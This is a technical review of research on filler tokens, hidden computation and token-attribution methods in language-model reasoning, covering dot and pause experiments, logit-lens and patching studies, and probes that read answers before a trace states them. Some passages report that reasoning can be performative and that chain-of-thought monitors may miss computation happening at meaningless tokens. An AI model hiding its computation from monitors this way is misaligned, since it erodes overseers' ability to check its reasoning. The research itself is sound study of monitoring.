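Pfau and colleagues suspected that researchers had tested the wrong tasks, so they designed one that suits parallel work. In this task, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of inputs such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which ends in 0.

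One way to solve this is to add up every pair of inputs and then look for a third input that completes one of the pairs. The sums don't depend on each other, so the model can use one dot per pair, computing the sum in one layer and looking for the third input in the next. A longer list therefore needs more dots but the same number of layers.

The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. With 12 inputs of three digits each, it reached 100% accuracy when it used dots. Without dots it reached 66%, which is close to guessing on their data, even though they trained that version for five times as long. With six inputs, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

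To check that the model was using the dots to compute the answer, they froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer, using fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the method above, because the model needs to add each pair only once and had nearly twice as many dots as pairs.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes what happens inside a small transformer of this kind. In the early layers, the tokens that best match the internal states at the dots are mostly numbers from the input and intermediate steps. Dots start to appear among the best matches at the third layer. At the fourth and final layer, dots are usually the best match and the numbers rank second. The model seems to calculate first, then prepare to write the next dot.

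Whether the dots helped depended on the training data. In the successful runs, half of the examples had dots and the other half had all the pair sums written out. A model trained on dots alone scored about 71% with 14 inputs, no better than a model without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. In eight of nine runs with these solutions, the model failed to use the dots. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that this wasn't a limit of the architecture.

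In other experiments, models learned to use meaningless tokens without training on written pair sums. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers could learn parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, with pause tokens but apparently not without them. They also cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, who improved a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by pretraining it to use up to 50 pause tokens before answering.

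### Gains without special training

Jang and colleagues tested spaces, newlines, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens as filler in models that had not been trained with it. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points in accuracy, while the larger ones gained much less. With more than 1,024 extra tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

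The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of token, length and test, so a typical gain is smaller. Jang and colleagues scored the model only on the probabilities of the answer letters. Filler could have raised the score by weakening the model's preference for one letter, without any extra reasoning about the question.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, then reported gains in much larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts his best-known result. On questions that require a chain of three facts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 18% to 34% correct when 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) came before the answer, without writing any reasoning.

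Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states they could examine. Each prompt began with five worked examples that also contained filler. The table gives percent accuracy without filler and with one of the better fillers.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
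| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | Find 3*y* − 79 when *y* = 2*x* − 21 and *x* = 51 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well for DeepSeek V3 on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less. Filler before the question didn't help. Filler can also turn right answers wrong, even when average accuracy rises. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, a counting sequence turned 135 of its 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right, but enough others went from right to wrong that the net gain was only about 3 points.

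### Reading what the model computed at the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the model was computing at these positions. This method applies the model's output layer to an internal state from some layer and reads off the most probable token. For the sum of two facts, the first number (such as 74 for tungsten) was clearest at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

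They then tested whether the answer depends on these states. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the saved keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. This raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. With the equations, copying changed the answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% switched to the other question's answer.

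The states at the dots affect the answer but usually don't determine it. Full switches were rare, probably because the model can still attend to the original question. The effect also depends on position. For the sum of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of the full change in rank, while the other 41 positions had little effect.

The equations showed the largest gains, although they form a chain in which each value depends on the one before. Dots could help here even if they add only parallel computation, because the chain is short enough for the model to work through within its layers. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 already did so correctly 31% of the time. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the order of the chain from lower to higher layers, spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value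 appeared just before the place where it was written. The dots thus seem to give the model more room for a calculation it can already attempt, without making the calculation any longer.

Brauer and colleagues also recovered the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They added up the logit-lens readings over all the dots and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model, which identified the values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions. That model relied heavily on context, such as the names of elements. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, its success fell from 82% to 36% when the list included only numbers. People who monitor models by reading their reasoning may therefore miss some of the computation behind an answer, even where much of it can still be recovered from internal states.

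### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested a wider range of models, mainly on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Its 17 fillers included counting, digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause". It reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, for the ten models for which the researchers could write the start of the answer. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

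| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
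| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

With 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The error should be somewhat smaller here because the comparisons use the same problems. The gains of 7 to 11 points are well beyond chance, while the changes for GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B are compatible with no effect.

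The other three models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 showed no clear gain from filler, and GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because it solved more than 98% of the problems without it. Opus 4.6's accuracy on nested arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, but most of that increase may be an artefact of which answers were counted. The model often ignored the instruction and wrote out real reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers. It did this more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems were easier. The published margin of error implies that only about 80 of the 1,000 problems remained.

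This effect was large for Opus 4.5. When the model wrote the counting tokens itself, it also reasoned in 61% of its answers and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers supplied the filler and the word "Answer:", it hardly ever reasoned and scored 57.0%. It scored 45.8% without filler, so about half of the apparent 21.6-point gain came from discarding the harder problems.

### Gains that don't involve the question

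Extra computation about the question can't explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no worked examples, and adding filler made of counting tokens raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy stayed at 60.7%. In another run, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with filler that was blocked in the same way.

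The blocked filler had no access to the numbers in the problem, so it couldn't have helped multiply them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by changing the positions of other tokens.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports another gain of this kind. The paper tested meaningless tokens in several places, and they helped only between the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) and the question. When they came at the end of the input, the model repeated them and scored zero. The model can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so filler before the question can't contain any information about it. The paper attributes the gain to a shift in the model's internal activations.

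This is nearly the reverse of what the other groups found. For Opus 4.5 on multiplication, repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question added 1.6, which could be chance. The conflict suggests that filler can help in at least two ways. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, the dots contained results specific to the question, and the answer partly depended on them. In other experiments, the extra tokens apparently changed how the model processed the rest of the prompt.

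A third experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that the choice of filler can affect what the model computes at the filler tokens. Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, and filler made of animal names helped it more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. A probe on the average internal state across the animal names predicted the right count up to 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for Fibonacci numbers.

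They also copied internal states from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. This recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy at every tested layer up to layer 30, about 40% at layer 60 and nothing from layer 70 onwards. Copying at the first layer is almost the same as swapping the words themselves, so recovery there is expected. The decline at later layers suggests that the rest of the model had taken most of what it uses from the filler by about layer 60.

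### Why the results differ

Whether filler helps depends a good deal on the task. It helps little when a model already solves nearly every problem, as GPT-5.5 does, or when the problem is far too hard for the model. School science questions, which made up much of the 2023 test, mostly require recalling one fact. The tasks with clear gains instead require several small operations that the model can do but often gets wrong without writing out the steps.

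Both 2026 studies tested Kimi K2.5, which allows a rough comparison on the same model. Brauer and colleagues raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. Baherwani and colleagues found no gain on nested arithmetic and a 3-point gain on multiplication. The studies also used different prompts and fillers, so the tasks may not be the only reason the gains differed.

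The table above shows that models also gain different amounts from the same filler on the same problems. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The smallest model gained most in the tests by Jang and colleagues, while Qwen3 480B gained 4 points on the letter questions in *Reading Between the Dots* and nothing on addition. It is also unclear why models from 2025 can use filler without the special training that Pfau and colleagues needed. Running the 2023 test on newer models would show how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the choice of tasks.

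The prompt can reverse a filler's effect. In one set of tests on Qwen3-235B, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples, and all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten. The fillers that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with them. The examples may teach the model that filler comes before a short answer. The 2023 prompt contained only the question, so the model may have treated the dots as an interruption.

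Some fillers disrupt the task. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines with ten examples, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and none after a list of animal names. After the animal names, it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, so testing this model with animal names alone would have made filler in general look very harmful.

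### Inserted filler and stock phrases

These experiments don't show that "Okay, let me think" supplies useful computation when a model writes it unprompted. In most of them, the model had to answer without written reasoning, so the filler gave it the only extra positions to compute at. A hundred dots after a 30-token question more than quadruple the number of positions, whereas a five-token phrase adds 0.25% to a 2,000-token trace, and the model can also compute at all the other positions. Baherwani and colleagues also note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from actual reasoning on the same problems.

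Stock phrases also influence what the model writes next. "Let me check" makes a check more likely, and "Wait" can begin a correction. Inserted filler usually has no further reasoning to influence, because the model has to answer immediately after it. The wording of a stock phrase and the extra token positions it adds could therefore each matter even if the other doesn't.

Replacing only the phrase with dots, and separately deleting it, as in the pens example, would help separate the two. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces, which removes the real reasoning along with the phrases. The replacement tokens would need to be chosen carefully, since animal names or scrambled numbers might disrupt the model in a way that the phrase did not. Using several kinds of filler would help show whether a drop in accuracy came from losing the phrase or from the tokens that replaced it.

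## Measuring influence inside the model

The studies of dots examined what a model does at meaningless tokens by using the logit lens and copying internal states. Researchers use similar tools to score every token in ordinary traces without changing the text.

### Three internal measures

Gradient attribution estimates how much the answer's probability depends on the internal state at each token. A simple version goes like this:

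1. Run the model on the question, the trace and the answer, and save the state at every token.
2. Compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each state. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens and layers.
3. Multiply each component of a token's state by the matching component of its gradient, and add up the products.

The sum predicts how far the log-probability would fall if the state became zero. Suppose the state at "42" in the pens problem has only two components, 2 and −1, with gradients 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which predicts that zeroing the state would multiply the answer's probability by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

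This treats the effect as a straight line, which is misleading when the model is already nearly certain. Suppose that a token raises an answer's log-odds from 0 to 10 and so its probability from 50% to almost 100%. At 10 the curve is nearly flat, and the gradient of the probability times the distance gives only 0.0005, although the token added 0.5. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along the path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

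IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the quantity to explain and i is one component of the input. In the example, this gives the full 0.5. A score can also be negative. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues against dismissing tokens with negative scores, because a wrong attempt can lower the answer's probability and still lead the model to the right approach.

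Erasing or patching a state measures its effect instead of predicting it. The researcher runs the model again with the state at one token set to zero, or replaced by a state from another run, and records how the output changes. This takes a new run for every token. An all-zero state also never occurs in normal use, and zeroing a state doesn't remove the token, because later positions still attend to it.

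Probing does not change the model's run. The researcher trains a probe on internal states from many traces to predict the model's final answer, then applies it to longer and longer prefixes of a new trace. A successful probe shows that the states contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information.

### MIST: necessity and sufficiency from two backward passes

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, combine the first two measures in a method called MIST, which selects tokens for shortened training traces. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who introduced the True-Thinking Score.) Write x for the question, c for the trace, a for the correct answer and hᵢ for the states at token i. Necessity is

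φᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c with hᵢ set to 0)

and sufficiency is

ψᵢ = log p(a | x, with hᵢ patched in) − log p(a | x)

The test for sufficiency runs the model on the question without a trace and patches the state at the last position, from which the model predicts the answer.

Computing both exactly would take two runs per token, or 500 for a trace of 250 tokens. MIST replaces them with straight-line approximations at each layer l:

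φ̂ᵢ = ⟨gradient at token i, hᵢ⟩

ψ̂ᵢ = ⟨gradient at the last position, hᵢ − h_last⟩

The angle brackets stand for the sum of products in step 3. The gradient for φ̂ comes from a run with the trace and the gradient for ψ̂ from a run without it, so two backward passes score the whole trace. MIST then averages each score over layers, giving more weight to layers that push the state towards the answer, and adds the two scores in a ratio of 60 to 40.

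The approximation is fairly accurate. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the top 30% of tokens by approximate necessity included 72% of the top 30% by exact necessity, compared with 30% expected by chance. The overlap for sufficiency was 68%.

The two exact measures hardly agree, however. On 100 MATH traces, their rank correlation was −0.07, and the overlap between their top 30% sets was 0.28, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Zhao, He and colleagues take this to mean that the measures capture complementary aspects of importance. Each ranking beat random selection on its own test, so neither is just noise, but which tokens count as most important depends heavily on the definition chosen.

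One of their examples suggests a reason. In a trace that works out $4 × 30 = $120, necessity is highest at the numbers, including the final 120. Sufficiency is highest at tokens related to buying, spending, currency and equality, which often come just before a number. At "=" or "$", the model's late layers hold a prediction of the next number. Patching that state into the last position may simply make the model write 120 there. If so, the sufficiency score partly measures how close a token is to a statement of the answer.

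### What MIST keeps

Zhao, He and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own correct traces, some complete and some cut to between 50% and 90% of their tokens. The table compares MIST with TokenSkip, averaged over the cuts. Accuracy is the difference in points from training on full traces, and length is the change in the number of tokens the model wrote after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Model | MIST, accuracy | MIST, length | TokenSkip, accuracy | TokenSkip, length |
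|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 | −21% | −4.3 | −20% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | −1.3 | −13% | −2.1 | −10% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3 | −9% | −4.1 | −10% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 | −11% | −2.3 | −14% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | −12% | +1.5 | −5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.8 | −21% | −4.3 | +1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 | −3% | −2.5 | −1% |

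MIST was more accurate in every row. The savings are modest because the models shortened their own traces much less than the training traces had been cut. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned model, so a lead of one or two points could be due to chance. A method that used only the size of the gradient at one layer lost 11.9 points on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, so how a method turns gradients into scores matters a lot.

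When MIST kept half of the tokens in GSM8K traces, it retained 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. This is consistent with greedy pruning, which removes symbols last. Some of these numbers are the answer itself, which scores high because the model can copy it. The analysis doesn't show how MIST treats formatting, because none of its seven categories covers newlines or punctuation.

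### High scores on indents and line breaks

Formatting tokens stand out in Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. The study examines how a suggestion in the prompt affects a reasoning trace, not what makes an answer correct. Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model read online posts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user said they thought the writer was in the wrong.

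Comparing freshly sampled traces would mix the suggestion's effect with random variation. Im and colleagues therefore kept each trace fixed, ran it under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. The rest of the method went like this:

1. They trained a small network to add a vector, which they call an edit, to the state at each token after a middle layer. Its goal was to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other.
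2. They used integrated gradients to divide the resulting improvement among the edits.
3. They removed single edits to check the scores.

In Gemma's traces, 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens by attribution, as were 23.3% of the double asterisks that mark bold text, 23.1% of double newlines and 11.3% of single newlines. One trace was about a writer who complained of a flight delay in front of the attendants. In that trace, the edit at a single indent, which simulated removing the suggestion, made the model more likely to write that the attendants had behaved badly and treated the writer unfairly.

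Im and colleagues describe the tokens that most often score high as mostly filler or words from the question, but the part about filler fits Gemma much better than DeepSeek. Their table lists the ten tokens that appear most often in the top 5%, which favours common tokens. An average token is in the top 5% only 5% of the time, so DeepSeek's full stops (5.3%) and commas (4.3%) are about average, and its list contains no whitespace. In both models, the word "wrong", which appears in the question, was at least as likely to score high as any formatting token on the list (29.5% in Gemma and 34.1% in DeepSeek).

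The edits also come from an added network, which may have learned to use convenient positions that the original model doesn't. To check this, Im and colleagues patched the model's own states from one prompt's run into the other's. Patching the whitespace in Gemma's traces removed 11.4% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Patching the question's tokens as well raised this to 16.2%, and the corresponding figure for DeepSeek was 19.3%. These reductions were 2.3 to 8.1 times those from patching the same number of random tokens. So the whitespace carries some of the suggestion's influence in Gemma, but patching it left most of the difference in place.

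### Why a formatting token might score high

One explanation is that models gather information about a phrase at the punctuation after it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found this for positive and negative sentiment. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases that expressed a preference when nothing irrelevant followed those phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation and common small words hurts performance, though deletion also makes the text unusual.

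How much this happens depends on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to draw conclusions from short lists of facts and rules. It set the states at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether they were necessary, and separately set all the other states to zero to test whether punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks, because in the last five layers the question mark alone was enough. The question mark ends the prompt, so the model probably predicts its answer from there anyway.

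Their swap test is more informative. They copied the state at the first full stop from a text that began "Ben is purple." into one that began "Dave is nice." and then asked whether Ben was purple. When they swapped the state at layer 4, the DeepSeek model answered as if it had read about Ben roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The swap hardly affected Gemma's answers.

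Formatting tokens may also attract attention by default. An attention head's weights over the available positions must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. Models often learn to put it on the first token or on punctuation, and researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Erasing a sink forces many heads to redistribute their attention and can disrupt the output even if the sink held no information about the text.

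Patching can separate these two explanations. If a newline is only a sink, replacing its state with that of the same newline in another run should change little. If it holds a summary, the swap should bring in the other run's content. In Gemma, the patched whitespace states moved the output towards the other prompt, so default attention can't fully explain the whitespace result.

Finally, the scores may depend on the attribution method. For each trace, Im and colleagues took the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones, and compared each edit's score with the measured effect of removing it. With integrated gradients, the median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. With RelP, another gradient-based method, it was only 0.18 and 0.16. Edit size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores look accurate partly because large edits have large effects. When the researchers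 included every token in a small set of traces, the correlation for integrated gradients was lower, so the scores are better at picking out a few extreme tokens than at ranking ordinary ones.

A different gradient can also give a different ranking. *GradCuit* (2026) measures how strongly each token responds to changes earlier in the model's input, rather than how strongly it affects what comes later. By this measure, connectives such as "because" and "therefore" score highest, ahead of punctuation.

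### The state and the word

In the experiment by Im and colleagues, the trace was the same under both prompts, so the indent was the same token in both runs, and any information that patching transferred must have come from the earlier text. The result shows that the position carried usable information, but not that the model needed an indent there. If the trace had a space or a different list marker at that point, the same information might have collected there or at the next word.

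The same limit applies to erasing the model's state at "42". This removes both the number and everything the model had gathered there about boxes and pens, so a large effect doesn't show which of these mattered. Testing the word itself requires changing it and letting the model recompute its states. If replacing a newline in a trace with a semicolon left the later probabilities unchanged, the choice of symbol didn't matter, even if erasing the state at that position would disrupt them.

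A state can also carry some information without carrying enough to answer. Newline states in Gemma hold part of a suggestion's influence, but when Candussio and colleagues patched newline states into shortened AIME traces, accuracy stayed near zero.

A failed patch at one position doesn't prove that the position is unused, because testing one token at a time misses information that is spread over many tokens or stored twice. In the experiment with animal names and Fibonacci numbers, Baherwani and colleagues found that patching a single filler token didn't transfer the benefit, but patching the whole sequence did.

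### Probes that find the answer early

A probe can follow the answer through a whole trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a prefix:

- a probe that takes a weighted average of the states so far, with weights it learns
- forcing the model to answer at once
- a text monitor, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the trace with instructions to say when it showed no clear preference

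Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and on the much harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if undecided although a confident answer can already be read from its internal states. They measured this as the difference between the rates at which two methods' accuracy rose over the trace, so a score of 0 means that both rose at the same rate.

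| Model | Benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probes were trained only on MMLU, so they might have missed answers that were present on GPQA. The forced answers need no training and show the same pattern, so missed answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The monitor was instructed to hold back when in doubt, which probably widens the gap on MMLU.

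A control with random labels adds little, because no probe could learn the right answers to new questions from such labels, however much computation it did. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on random answers, found that it predicted at chance, and concluded that the real probe reads out information instead of working out the answer itself. The agreement with forced answers is again better evidence for this.

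A linear probe that reads one position at a time predicted the answer only 32% of the time, where chance is about 28%, while a probe that combines positions reached 88%. So even when a model's answer is clear from its states as a whole, a simple probe usually can't predict it from the state at an arbitrary token.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but the model can still change its answer after the probe becomes confident. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. The model then changed its answer to account for the question specifying Python 3.

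Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations were less common in MMLU traces where DeepSeek-R1 was confident throughout, at a combined 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in other MMLU traces. Boppana and colleagues write that such moments occur almost exclusively in traces with large changes in confidence, but that is too strong, because the rate in confident traces was still nearly half the rate in the others. They also found no consistent link in timing between these moments and jumps in the probe's confidence, so the probe doesn't show that a particular "Wait" changed the model's answer.

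### Difficulty or model family?

Scalena and colleagues found that how early a model settled on its answer depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma-4-26B settled after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The two studies selected different traces, though. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those problems.

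Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers either before or after the point where the answer settled in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after that point, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards making the later alterations look less harmful, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when they were made. When the earlier numbers were altered, it had only the damaged part and no later text from which to recover.

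### An answer about to appear

A probe may also pick up the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B's states at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, in traces that ended correctly and hadn't yet named the right one. The probes identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Accuracy on the final answer rose only as the model got close to writing it in its conclusion, from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

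This doesn't overturn *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU in thinking mode, with a probe that read the whole prefix, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That setting is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used. Because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once, Han and colleagues can't tell which change reversed the result.

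Changing the state that a probe or lens reads can show whether the model uses it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the component of the internal states that points towards the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a logic benchmark. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction for that decision reversed its choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often justified the new choice. The low end of that range shows that a signal can predict a choice well even when steering along it rarely changes the choice.

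## Judging importance from the text alone

Rollouts, edits and probes all require access to the model. A person reading a trace, or a second language model grading it, often has only the text. If careful reading could show which steps changed the answer, most of the resource-intensive methods would be unnecessary.

### Human readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with university degrees on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later target sentence, and noted whether the target's meaning changed. Each of the 50 questions showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when deleted. Participants had to identify that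 sentence. As a hint, they saw what the model had written in place of the target after the deletion.

They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a choice, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four marked sentences, the one that changed the target was the stock phrase "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Another restates the problem, including the 60 metres, so it looks like the obvious choice, but the model could still get that distance from the problem itself.

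The test measures influence on a later sentence. It provides little evidence about influence on the final answer, since both models solved all of these problems anyway. It may also understate the readers' ability. The models always wrote their most probable token, so where two continuations were nearly tied, a tiny change in the probabilities could produce a different sentence, which no reader could be expected to predict. Sampling each target sentence many times would show how large the effects were.

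### Judges against rollouts

Du and colleagues asked language models to find the steps that change the final answer. They had already identified these steps with rollouts, measuring advantage against the model's own answer. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. For each step, a judge received the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and the step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. In the prompt, the researchers warned the judges that most steps are routine.

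The main results are for responses by Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode. Only 1.8% of their steps were consequential, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore measured precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall, the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. If 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential and a judge flags ten steps, six of them correctly, its precision is 60% and its recall is 33%.

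Flagging more steps raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two into a single score, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one.

A perfect judge would still score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. To set a realistic target, Du and colleagues built a noise ceiling:

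1. Split the rollouts at each step at random into two halves.
2. Estimate every step's advantage from the first half, and rank the steps by the size of the estimate.
3. Label the consequential steps using only the second half.
4. Score the ranking against these labels.

The score was about 0.6. A version that takes the labels from all the rollouts is more optimistic, because the estimates and the labels then share some of their noise. An advantage estimated from 25 rollouts before the step and 25 after it has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so a judge given the true advantages would probably rank the steps better, and 0.6 isn't a strict upper limit.

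The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored 0.021, close to chance. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the best judge scored 0.080.

Du and colleagues also asked the judges to estimate, after each step, the probability of reaching the final answer, and then subtracted neighbouring estimates. This did no better than chance with any judge. The subtraction combines the errors of two separate estimates, while the true difference is nearly always close to zero.

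### Trained critics

Next, they fine-tuned the same four models as critics, which output a number instead of writing out a judgement. They trained the critics on 80% of the data for five benchmarks to predict the value at each step, and used the difference between neighbouring predictions as the advantage. AMC 2023 was not in the training data. The table shows the range across the four critics, separately for responses with wrong and right final answers.

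| Measure | Wrong answers, critics | Wrong answers, ceiling | Right answers, critics | Right answers, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, five benchmarks | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, five benchmarks | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
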